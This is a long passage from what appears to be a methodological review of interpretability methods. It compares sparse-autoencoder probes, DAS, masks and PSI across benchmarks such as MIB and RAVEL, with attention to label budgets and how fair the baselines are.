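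An SAE feature did well in one case of real label noise. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than the 128-feature SAE probe did, and logistic regression agreed much less often than either. Across all sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate, so the single feature must have done worse on sentences with correct labels. It would therefore help mainly in finding suspect labels.

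*Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data that closely resemble the training data. This is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes both with noisy labels and on test data that differed from the training data. On eight tasks with changed test data, such as translated texts, SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. One feature detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

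### A dictionary scored against known features

Nobody knows the full set of true features in a real language model, so when an SAE probe fails, it is hard to tell whether the dictionary is poor or the concept has no direction of its own. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this uncertainty by generating artificial activations. Its standard dataset has 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general "parent" feature is active.

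They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million of these activations and treated every SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembled. They scored the detectors by F1, as in the Stack Exchange experiments, but weighted false positives and false negatives equally.

The best type of SAE reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes reached 0.974. Since every true feature is a direction by construction, nonlinear concepts can't explain the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in the design and training of current SAEs.

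Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not match label budgets in their comparison, however. They trained the probes on 1.6 million of 2 million activations, each labelled for the 4,096 most frequent features, which makes about 6.6 billion yes-or-no training labels. They also used 200,000 of the training activations to tune a detection threshold for each probe. They counted an SAE feature as active whenever its value was above zero, so tuning that threshold might close part of the gap. The SAEs had an advantage too, because the researchers matched each SAE feature to its concept using the true directions, which no investigator of a real model would know.

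The scores therefore compare a probe that has almost unlimited labels with an SAE whose feature selection doesn't count toward any label budget. The same artificial data could also be used to plot the missing learning curve. Training the probes on 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled activations, and choosing SAE features with the same labels, would show how many labels the probes need to overtake the SAE, if they start behind it.

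### A lead with 8 to 96 labelled proteins

The clearest result in favour of SAEs with few labels comes from protein models, not text models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) used ESM2, which learns from amino-acid sequences much as a language model learns from words. They predicted laboratory measurements such as how brightly a protein fluoresces. These measurements are expensive, so small labelled datasets are normal in this field.

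They trained linear probes on 8, 24, 96 or 384 measured sequences, using either SAE features, the activations of the layer that the SAE reconstructs, or the model's output scores. Unlike Kantamneni and colleagues, they gave the probe all 4,096 SAE features rather than a selected subset. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values when training and test sequences come from a random split, averaged over the study's six sets of measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

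| Input to the probe | 8 labels | 24 labels | 96 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Layer activations | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Output scores | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The SAE's lead over the layer activations is 0.02 to 0.03 up to 96 labels and less than 0.01 at 384, which is roughly what one would expect if a dictionary helps most with few labels. But the lead is small compared with the standard deviation over nine runs, which was about 0.15 to 0.19 for each set of measurements with eight labels. One protein, a green fluorescent protein, also accounts for about two thirds of the lead at 24 labels, and output scores predicted that protein better than the SAE did at both 8 and 24 labels.

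Tsui and colleagues report that the SAE did better than both alternatives in 67% (16 of 24) of the random-split comparisons. Three of the 16 are ties when rounded to two decimal places. The SAE led on three of the six sets with eight labels and on five with 96. It did better than both alternatives in 58% of all the tests, which include harder ones where the test sequences have mutations at unfamiliar positions.

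Tsui and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each set of measurements, using unlabelled sequences related to the protein being measured, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used the general GemmaScope SAEs for headlines, medical texts and computer code. The specialised unlabelled data may explain why the results differ. Training an SAE on text from the domain of a language task would test this.

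The protein study also used probes trained on 24 sequences to design new proteins, which is closer to intervening on a model. SAE steering produced the best variant on five of the six sets and tied for best on the sixth. The alternatives may have been weak, though. On one set with measured values for every possible variant, SAE steering reached 3.89 and random mutation reached 3.61, while both methods based on ESM2 without an SAE reached only 1.69. Those methods also searched for variants by a different procedure, so the SAE features alone may not explain the difference.

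### Stronger baselines and missing curves

For language models, it is harder to tell whether the reported advantages come from SAEs or from the choice of baseline. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes did slightly better on a single dataset when they used each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their own datasets, the share on which SAE probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that could also combine information from several tokens. They also cite a 2024 code-generation case study in which, with little labelled data, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at preventing a model from writing regular expressions. The probing experiments do not contradict that result, because it concerns control of the model's output.

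*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares SAE features with raw coordinates from a matrix decomposition, which involves no sparse training. It uses the same 600 labelled texts and the same selection procedure to choose one detector per class from each pool. The chosen raw coordinates did better on 1,200 other texts. The pools differed in size, and 600 is not a very small number of labels, but the experiment isolates the effect of the dictionary better than comparing an SAE feature with a full probe.

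In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained linear, SAE and other probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with balanced training, adding many negative examples raised average AUROC by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for honesty (340 negatives). These averages pool the five best probes, so they do not show whether SAE probes beat linear ones. The term "ten labels" is ambiguous in this setting, since ten positives with 1,750 negatives add up to 1,760 labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed all the probes' settings in advance, which avoids using labels for validation but can favour whichever method suits those settings.

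They also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the number of positives with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made performance worse, and some of the generated emails were very similar. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reviews literature consistent with this, in which probes stop improving after a certain amount of data but continue to benefit from new kinds of data.

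Two recent studies plot SAE performance against the number of labels. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a toxicity classifier built from SAE features kept about 99% of its performance when feature selection used only 10% of the labelled data. This shows that selection needs few labels for that concept, but an ordinary probe might hold up just as well with fewer labels.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) compared five types of SAE on sorting scientific papers into eight fields, with 1 to 256 labels per field. The best type learns to predict a neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing its own input. The paper summarises each performance curve by its average height on a logarithmic scale of label counts. This gives small budgets plenty of weight, but two methods whose curves cross could have the same average. The classification test has no probe on raw activations, so it shows which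 SAE is best with few labels, but not whether any SAE is better than using the raw activations.

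## MIB: the same counterfactual pairs for every method

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses the same counterfactual pairs to train DAS's directions and to train masks over neurons, principal components and SAE features. SAEBench and Chaudhary and Geiger's work had also used counterfactual labels with SAEs, but only for facts about cities and Nobel laureates. MIB adds multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and sentence completion, with training sets of 110 to 100,000 examples. Each task has a training set of one fixed size, so MIB compares methods at equal numbers of labelled pairs but does not show how they would rank with more or fewer.

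These experiments form MIB's causal variable track. A second track compares ways of finding circuits, the connected components that carry out a whole task.

### The position of an answer and its letter

MIB's simplest task consists of multiple-choice questions that state the answer before asking for it. One question states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and offers grey, black, white and brown under the letters A to D. The model should answer "D".

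Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the language model first finds the position of the right option (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position. Their causal model has one variable for the answer's position and another for the answer token, which is the letter. It does not specify how the language model finds the position.

To tell the two variables apart, MIB pairs each base question with sources that change the answer's position, the option letters, or both. The table lists three invented sources for the box question, whose own answer is D, and shows what should happen with each.

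| Source question | Source's own answer | Expected answer if the position is copied | Expected answer if the token is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer second, letters A, B, C, D | B | B | B |
| Answer fourth, letters K, M, R, T | T | D | T |
| Answer second, letters K, M, R, T | M | B | M |

In the last row, copying the position should make the model answer B, the second option letter in the base question. Copying the token should make it answer M, which isn't one of the base question's options.

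MIB fixes which source inputs are paired with each base input, for both training and testing. Two methods therefore have equal budgets whether you count pairs, prompts or facts.

### An average over layers and a best layer

Mueller and colleagues repeat the search at every layer. Within a layer, they try a few tokens, such as the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option, and keep the one with the highest score. They report interchange intervention accuracy both averaged over all layers and at the best layer. On the answer's position in Gemma-2-2B, for example, DAS averages 77% and reaches 93% at its best layer.

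The two figures can differ a lot, as the example with the box shows. A method that copies nothing always leaves the answer at D, which is correct for the position in one row out of three and never correct for the token. A method that copies the whole activation from a late layer, where the model has already selected a letter, always produces the source's answer, which is correct for the token in every row and for the position in one row out of three.

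The published results fit this reasoning. Mueller and colleagues include copying the whole activation as a baseline, and at its best layer it scores 100% for the answer token in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. So a perfect best-layer score for the token doesn't show that a method has separated it from anything else. The baseline can also score well on the position, probably at a layer where the model has identified the right option but not yet retrieved its letter. In Qwen-2.5, with half a billion parameters, the baseline reaches 99% at its best layer but averages 49% across layers, while DAS reaches 100% and averages 78%.

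The averages are therefore more informative here. They are also less affected by luck, since the best layer's score is the highest of many attempts. The multiple-choice test sets contain only 50 questions each. Even if each question comes with three sources, an accuracy of 77% in one layer has a standard error of more than 3 points.

### Choosing units or learning directions

MIB removes the largest inequality in RAVEL's original comparison by using counterfactual pairs instead of attribute labels to choose which SAE features to swap. But the labelled pairs still have less influence over a mask than over DAS, because a mask can only select from existing units, while DAS learns the directions themselves from the pairs. If no feature in an SAE's dictionary corresponds to the answer's position, even the best mask will be a compromise, however many pairs it trains on.

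The freedom to choose new directions requires many more parameters. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so a mask over neurons has 2,304 parameters. For the answer token, DAS uses half as many directions as there are entries, so its matrix has 1,152 × 2,304, or about 2.7 million, parameters. Because both methods use the same counterfactual pairs in MIB, a gap between them reflects the value of choosing new directions and any difference in how well the two procedures train, rather than the number of labels.

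Comparing the masks with each other is even cleaner, because they use the same labels and selection procedure and differ only in their units. SAEs still have the advantage of the unlabelled text used to build their dictionaries.

### Training sets from 110 to 100,000 examples

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built on MIB, lists the dataset sizes. Most tasks have a public test set and a private one of the same size.

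| Task | Training | Validation | Each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (colours) | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| Science questions, challenging | 1,119 | 299 | 586 |
| Science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 |
| Indirect objects | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 |
| RAVEL (cities) | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |

These numbers count instances. An instance can have more than one source, so there may be more pairs than instances. There can also be far fewer facts than instances. For example, RAVEL has 100,000 training instances here but only 3,552 cities in its full dataset.

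The next table gives each method's accuracy averaged over layers, with Gemma-2-2B first and Llama-3.1-8B second. The columns for neurons, components and SAE features all show results for masks.

| Task and concept | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 52 / 53 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Multiple choice: token | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 57 / 65 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |
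| Easy science: position | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 64 / 72 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| Easy science: token | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 78 / 84 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
| Addition: carry, preprint | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 37 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |
| Addition: carry, conference paper | 56 / 54 | 42 / 47 | 39 / 37 | 42 / 38 | 27 / 35 |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 63 / 62 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| RAVEL: country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 47 / 48 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
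| RAVEL: language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 53 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |

DAS has the highest average everywhere except on addition in Gemma, where two versions of the MIB paper give different figures. It leads the SAE mask by 26 points for the answer's position in Gemma and by 19 in Llama. DAS used the same kind of label as the other methods in MIB, whereas it had a better kind in RAVEL's original comparison.

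The SAE mask never has a higher average than the mask over neurons. Both masks train on the same pairs, so a lack of labels for the SAE does not explain this result either. The SAE mask has more entries to learn, which might hurt it on the smallest task, but it also trails neurons by 9 to 14 points on the easy science questions, where the training set is about 20 times larger. At the best layer, SAE features beat neurons in only one case on Mueller and colleagues' project page, the continent in Gemma, where they score 72 and neurons score 71.

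Comparing best layers also suggests why more labels might not have made the SAE competitive. In all eight multiple-choice and science results for Gemma and Llama, the SAE mask scores lower at its best layer than copying the whole activation does at its own. For the answer's position in the colour questions, for example, Gemma scores 65 with the SAE mask and 77 with the whole activation. A mask over neurons could always match the whole-activation score by selecting every neuron, but an SAE mask can't do the same by selecting every feature, because the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its base value. Some of the information needed for the swap may lie in that part, which no choice of features can change. Imperfect training of the masks could also explain some of the gap.

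The indirect-object task uses a different score. GPT-2 small reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues search four attention heads, identified by earlier research, for two signals: which name is the subject (the giver) and where it stands in the sentence. They first fit a linear formula that predicts from these signals how strongly the model prefers the indirect object. The label for each pair is a number produced by this formula, not a word, and the score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. For the subject's position, DAS scores 2.20, the neuron mask 2.22 and copying the whole heads 2.45. For the name, they score 2.08, 2.35 and 2.82. DAS's ability to choose new directions therefore helps with the name but makes almost no difference for the position. MIB has no SAE result for this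 task.

### Two sets of figures for addition

The carry experiment tests whether a model adding two-digit numbers represents the carried 1 as a separate quantity. On Gemma-2-2B, DAS scores 31 and the SAE mask 32 in the preprint and in the competition report that reprints its figures. In the version Mueller and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, DAS scores 56 and the SAE mask 42. The Llama figures are the same in both versions.

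The difference matters because trivial methods score higher than you might expect. Half of the pairs use a random source, and in half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer should not change. It should change in all the other pairs. A method that copies nothing is therefore right on a quarter of the pairs and scores 25%. DAS scores only slightly better in the preprint, at 31. At its best layer DAS scores 35, the same as copying the whole activation, so on those figures it has found nothing specific to the carry.

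Copying the whole activation from a late layer could score close to 50%. In one pair of the second kind, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base changes the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer. Mueller and colleagues design these pairs to leave most of the sum unchanged so that an intervention has fewer side effects, but this means a method that copies the source's answer gets pairs like this one right. In Llama, copying the whole activation reaches 45% at its best layer, and the SAE mask's 55% is not far above that.

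DAS reaches 65% in Llama and, according to the conference paper, 69% in Gemma. These scores are higher than either trivial method could produce, but well short of the 93% it reaches for the answer's position. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in both models. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that no set of directions can capture. If the models have no such variable, more training pairs would not help any method.

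The safest basis for ranking the methods is the Llama result, where DAS leads the SAE mask by 54 to 38. The Gemma result favors DAS in one version of the paper and shows no difference in the other.

### Does DAS need many pairs?

On the colour questions, DAS does not need a large training set to lead the neuron mask, even though it has many more numbers to adjust. For the answer token in Gemma, DAS has about 24,000 adjustable numbers for every training question, compared with about 21 for the neuron mask, and it scores 11 points higher on new questions. In Qwen, DAS scores 86 and the neuron mask scores 46.

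If anything, DAS's lead over SAE features is larger on small training sets. It is 14 to 26 points on the colour questions and 8 to 11 on RAVEL, which has about 900 times as many training examples. This doesn't show that DAS does best with few pairs, because the tasks differ in much more than size. The colour questions all follow the same pattern and contain the information needed to answer them, so a hundred examples may cover most of what the test requires. The RAVEL prompts depend on facts about thousands of cities. For the carry, DAS also learns only 16 directions. In Gemma, that means about 37,000 adjustable numbers for 34,400 training instances, far fewer per instance than on the colour questions.

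The best comparison of training sizes in MIB is between the colour questions and the easy science questions. Both use the same causal model with the same two variables, but the science questions have about 20 times as many training examples (2,251 compared with 110). The science questions also require knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply, so difficulty varies along with training size.

| Lead of DAS over | Concept | Colour questions (110) | Easy science (2,251) |
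|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Position | 26 / 19 | 22 / 19 |
| SAE features | Token | 22 / 14 | 18 / 14 |
| Neurons | Position | 14 / 11 | 13 / 5 |
| Neurons | Token | 11 / 8 | 6 / 3 |
| Principal components | Position | 25 / 24 | 12 / 2 |
| Principal components | Token | 38 / 29 | 10 / 4 |

DAS's lead over SAE features hardly changes in either Gemma or Llama. Its lead over principal components shrinks sharply, and in Llama it almost disappears. If this is an effect of training size, it contradicts the expectation about DAS, because the simpler method's performance drops most when there are few examples.

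Mueller and colleagues suggest that principal components do badly on the colour questions because there are only about 100 examples. This is plausible, because principal component analysis of n activations can find at most n − 1 directions of variation, and even a few hundred directions would fall far short of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations. The concept may lie partly in the dimensions left out.

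This is a shortage of texts, though, not labels, because principal component analysis doesn't use the counterfactual answers. An investigator with 110 labelled questions could run the analysis on thousands of unlabelled ones and use the labels only to train the mask. MIB uses the training data for both steps, so reducing the number of labelled questions also reduces the text available for the analysis. SAEs don't have this problem because their dictionaries are already trained. A fair experiment with few labels would give principal component analysis a fixed supply of unlabelled activations, as SAEs already have.

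A learning curve would require training every method on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the addition pairs and testing them all on the same 1,000 pairs. MIB's published training sets make this possible, but the benchmark reports results for only one training-set size per task. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses the same benchmark to test a method that works without the labelled answers.

### Non-linear featurizers in the 2025 shared task

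BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers in 2025 to improve on MIB's results. One team entered the causal variable track, with two methods that both extend DAS. Its non-linear method adds two layers at the stage where DAS combines the base and source activations:

h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

GeLU is a smoother version of ReLU, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the matrices W_u and W_d along with the rest of the parameters. The other method, orthogonal, uses only the tanh, without the matrices.

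| Task and concept | Model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | – | 81 |
| Multiple choice: token | Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | – | 95 |
| Multiple choice: position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Multiple choice: token | Qwen-2.5 | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Addition: carry | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 53 | – |
| RAVEL: continent | Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 84 | 83 |
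| RAVEL: country | Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| RAVEL: language | Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 72 | 72 |

The non-linear method beats DAS on every task where it was tested, including the one with 110 training examples. Its extra flexibility evidently helps even with a small training set, at least on questions as uniform as these. Its gains on the colour questions are small, at 1 to 4 points on a test with 50 questions, compared with 8 to 12 points on RAVEL. The larger gains on RAVEL could mean that a more flexible method makes better use of more pairs, but they are equally consistent with facts about cities being stored in a more complicated way than the position of an answer. On addition, where Mueller and colleagues had raised the possibility of a non-linear carry variable, the orthogonal method does no better than DAS.

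Tuning may account for some of the gains. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings for their baselines, including DAS. The competition's call for submissions, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), let participants develop their methods on the public validation and test sets and submit to the leaderboard twice a week. Between the call in May and the deadline in August, a team could have received more than 20 scores from the private test set. Nothing suggests that this team did so, but if it used any such scores to make choices, they would count toward its label budget under the rules applied to the other methods.

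Arad and colleagues raise a more basic concern about the non-linear method, which is that a flexible enough featurizer (their term for the function that turns activations into features) may be able to locate almost any variable, including one the language model does not use. They compare this to an old problem with probes, which can memorise the right answers for their training data instead of reading them from the activations.

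*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reuses the task from the first DAS experiments, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. With linear directions, interchange intervention accuracy was lower in some layers than in others, so the scores seemed to show where the network held its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the differences between layers disappeared. A method that succeeds equally well in every layer doesn't show where those results are held, which was the purpose of using it. MIB averages over layers, so it would still score such a method higher than DAS.

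This worry may apply less to the competition entry than to non-linear methods in general, because the team used its extra non-linear layers only during training. If the final intervention is an ordinary swap of directions, those layers helped find the directions but cannot compute the answer during the test. Arad and colleagues still want further controls before they accept that the model itself uses the features as variables.

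## Programmable Semantic Interventions: what a counterfactual dataset contributes

MIB gives every method the same counterfactual pairs, so its scores cannot show how much the pairs contribute. Besides the expected answers, a counterfactual dataset supplies a pairing of sources with bases and a pool of source prompts. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis measured this contribution by changing the pairing and the pool separately on one MIB task, the multiple-choice questions about colours.

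Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) learns the same kind of subspace as DAS but takes its training targets from the unaltered model's answers.

### A list of answers and a transfer rule

One question in the task states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and offers four colours under the letters X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the model should answer "C". To locate the position of the right option, the investigator lists the letters in order (X, C, P, A) and sets a transfer rule. In this task, the rule is that the base takes the source's probability at each position.

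Suppose the source is another question, with the letters K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is right. PSI runs the unaltered model on the source and reads the probability of each listed letter. If the model gives 0.70 to D and 0.05 to each of the others, the list captures Z = 0.85 of the model's probability. Dividing by Z gives a distribution over the four positions:

q(source) = (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.82)

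This becomes the target for the base, where the fourth letter is A. After the swap, the model should give A 82% of the probability it puts on the coconut question's four letters, whereas DAS would train towards "A" alone.

PSI combines the base and source activations with the same formula as DAS and trains the matrix W on a cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ τᵢ log p(oᵢ | base input, with h_new in place of h_base)

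Here oᵢ is the base's i-th listed answer and τᵢ is its target probability. Because p(oᵢ) = qᵢZ and the targets add up to 1, the loss splits into two terms:

loss = −Σ τᵢ log qᵢ − log Z

where q and Z now come from the altered model. The first term is small when the altered model divides its probability among the listed answers as the target requires. The second is small when the model puts most of its probability on the list. For most tasks, Muratore and Mathis use only the first term. Keeping both lowered accuracy on the colour questions from 90.8% to 89.0%, but it helped on addition, where an answer runs over several tokens and the model can drift to a number outside the list.

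PSI shuffles the prompts in every training batch so that each one gets a different prompt as its source. Training on the model's own distribution has a precedent in Concept DAS, a DAS-based steering method introduced in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*. Geiger and colleagues also used random pairing in the first DAS experiments, where they sampled the source inputs and ran a causal model to get the answers. MIB uses a fixed list of pairs, but DAS does not require one.

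### PSI against DAS, before and after matching

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy averaged over layers, with PSI first and MIB's published DAS score second. Both methods use the same number of directions in each case.

| Task and concept | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 76 / 77 | 80 / 77 | 75 / 78 |
| Colour questions: token | 94 / 95 | 98 / 94 | 92 / 86 |
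| Easy science: position | 71 / 76 | 80 / 74 | – |
| Easy science: token | 95 / 88 | 97 / 88 | – |
| Addition: carry | 38 / 31 | 52 / 54 | – |
| RAVEL: continent | 68 / 75 | 64 / 75 | – |
| RAVEL: country | 54 / 57 | 54 / 58 | – |
| RAVEL: language | 59 / 62 | 60 / 63 | – |

Outside RAVEL, PSI has a higher average than DAS in 7 of 12 cases, by up to 9 points. At the best layer, PSI matches or beats DAS in 10 of the 12 cases and trails by one point in the other two. Readers could take these results as evidence that the model's own answers make better training targets than correct ones.

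However, the two methods were trained differently. The published DAS baselines learned only from the benchmark's curated pairs and took fewer optimiser updates. On the colour questions in Gemma, PSI trained on 383 prompts, which takes 768 updates for 32 passes at 16 prompts per batch. The ablation described below uses 544 updates for the curated list.

To remove this difference, Muratore and Mathis retrained the benchmark's own version of DAS to locate the answer's position at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Both methods learned 16 directions from 12,256 training examples in 768 updates, with the same batch sizes and three random seeds. They scored the final state of each run instead of using labels to choose the best-scoring checkpoint.

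| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, first term only | 90.2 | 0.5 |
| PSI, keeping Z at the base's original level | 92.0 | 1.4 |
| PSI, both terms | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| DAS | 91.7 | 0.9 |

DAS scores between the versions of PSI. The test has 122 pairs, each worth about 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point gap between DAS and the usual version of PSI is about two pairs. On this evidence, the two methods perform about equally well.

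This is a useful correction to the published ranking, but it covers only one concept in one layer of one model, and PSI already trailed DAS by a point on that concept in the published comparison. PSI's largest leads are on the answer token in the science questions, where nobody has rerun DAS with more training. Muratore and Mathis attribute PSI's leads partly to the extra data and updates, which is plausible, but they measured the effect of matching these only on a concept where PSI had no lead.

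Rerunning a baseline can also change its score for other reasons. For the name in the indirect-object task, Muratore and Mathis got an error of 2.93 when they ran DAS themselves, compared with the published 2.08. Their error is slightly worse than the 2.82 from copying the whole attention head, so the advantage of learned directions in MIB's published result for the name may not be reliable. For the carry in Gemma, they could reproduce the preprint's figures from the released code, which makes the preprint's DAS score of 31 more credible than the conference paper's 56. If 56 were right, PSI would trail DAS by 18 points there instead of leading by 7.

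Methods with equal averages can also differ on particular kinds of pairs. When base and source differ only in the answer's position, PSI and DAS both score 100%. When the option letters differ too, DAS scores 85.6% and PSI 79.3%. These pairs best separate the position from the letter, so DAS may have isolated the position slightly better. But there are only 37 of them, and the gap is a little over two pairs.

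Another test suggests that the two methods found much the same thing. Muratore and Mathis took the subspaces trained on questions with capital-letter labels and applied them, unchanged, to questions with other labels. With lowercase letters in both base and source, the position transferred in 100% of pairs for both PSI and DAS. When the base had digits and the source had capitals, it transferred in fewer than half of the pairs for both methods, although the model correctly answers 95% of the questions with digits. When the options have digits, the model must partly rely on something that neither method captures.

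A test like this provides evidence beyond the accuracy score. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that researchers using DAS usually assume that a low training loss is sufficient evidence for the hypothesis. Muratore and Mathis caution that a subspace with high accuracy need not be unique and can change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the concept.

### Shuffled pairs and a smaller pool

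The supervision ablation uses the same concept and layer. Muratore and Mathis kept the number of directions, the optimiser and the 544 updates fixed, and used the 108 prompts that serve as bases in MIB's list. They varied how they chose the source for each base, and whether the target was the correct counterfactual answer or the model's own distribution. The last row below reports a separate run on the full pool of prompts.

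| Bases | Sources | Training target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | From MIB's list, paired as listed | Correct answer | 91.40 |
| 108 | From MIB's list, paired as listed | Model's distribution | 89.94 |
| 108 | From MIB's list, shuffled | Correct answer | 90.06 |
| 108 | From MIB's list, shuffled | Model's distribution | 89.87 |
| 108 | The 108 bases themselves | Model's distribution | 84.24 |
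| 383 | The same 383 prompts, at random | Model's distribution | 90.84 |

Shuffling the sources pairs each base with a source that MIB's designers did not choose for it. This lowers the score by 0.07 points when the target is the model's distribution and by 1.34 when it is the correct answer. The first drop is worth far less than a single test pair. The second is worth less than two test pairs, and with three seeds it could be noise or a small real effect.

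Replacing the list's sources with the bases themselves lowers the score by 5.63 points, or about seven test pairs, the only large drop in the experiment. A curated list brings in additional prompts, but matching each base with the right source does not seem to help much. Random pairing over all 383 eligible prompts recovers nearly all of the loss, reaching 90.84 compared with 91.40 for full supervision. That run probably also had more updates, since it made 32 passes over a larger pool, so the extra prompts may not account for the whole recovery.

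The correct answers contribute little here because all of the prompts had passed MIB's filter for correct answers, which also limits the finding. The two kinds of target therefore differ only in whether they include the model's uncertainty. The gain of 1.46 points from correct answers on the listed pairs can't come from extra knowledge about which option is right, but it may come from the sharper target. In the matched runs, where PSI paired prompts at random, the sharper target did worse, scoring 88.6 compared with 90.2 for the full distribution.

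The filter used the correct answers to all 440 training prompts, 383 of which Gemma gets right. Without the filter, PSI's accuracy fell by 1.8 points in Qwen, about twice the drop in Gemma.

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) used the same task and model but removed a different part of DAS, gradient descent, while keeping the causal model's answers. Their procedure swaps many candidate parts of the activation, records how each swap changes the output, and matches these changes to the ones the causal model predicts. Used with principal components, it came within 3.5 points of full DAS. Using it first to choose where DAS should search made DAS about 20 times faster, with similar accuracy. This fits with the ablation, since it suggests that a method can lack one of DAS's usual parts and still keep much of the performance on these questions.

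### 251 pairs against 12,000

The ablation supports counting label budgets in distinct prompts instead of pairs. The 108 bases alone allow 108 × 107 = 11,556 ordered pairs. PSI normally draws new sources for every batch, so the run that scored 84.24 could have seen up to 544 × 16 = 8,704 different pairs, while MIB's list supplies only a few hundred. If the budget were counted in pairs, the run with the small pool would have had many times more supervision than the runs that beat it by over 5 points.

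Ranking the runs by number of prompts gives a more sensible order, provided the count includes the sources. The figure of 108 prompts covers only the bases. The training pool of 440 is four times MIB's 110 training questions, which suggests it contains each question and its three sources. If so, the list adds perhaps 250 distinct sources to the 108 bases, making about 360 prompts. Full supervision on 108 bases would then use almost the same number of distinct inputs as random pairing over 383 prompts, and their scores differ by about half a point. The run with 108 distinct inputs does clearly worse.

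Counting prompts changes the matched comparison in the same way. After filtering, DAS had 251 curated pairs and went through them about 49 times. PSI drew up to 12,256 pairs from its 383 prompts. PSI therefore used up to 49 times as many different pairs as DAS, but the two methods used similar numbers of distinct prompts and performed equally well.

This is still indirect evidence about quantity, because the smaller pool also contained a different kind of prompt. MIB built the listed sources in the same way as the test sources, so the 108 bases may be worse sources because they resemble the test sources less, rather than because there are fewer of them. Training with 108 sources drawn from the list would separate the two explanations. Two pool sizes are also too few for a learning curve, and 108 prompts is far more than an investigator with scarce labels would have.

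It therefore helps to report both the number of pairs and the number of unique examples. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which applies DAS to addition and subtraction in text and images, comes close to this. It splits the examples into training, validation and test sets before forming pairs within each set. Its standard runs use at most 4,096 training pairs, and it separately reports using up to 3,584 unique training examples to compute the principal components from which DAS starts.

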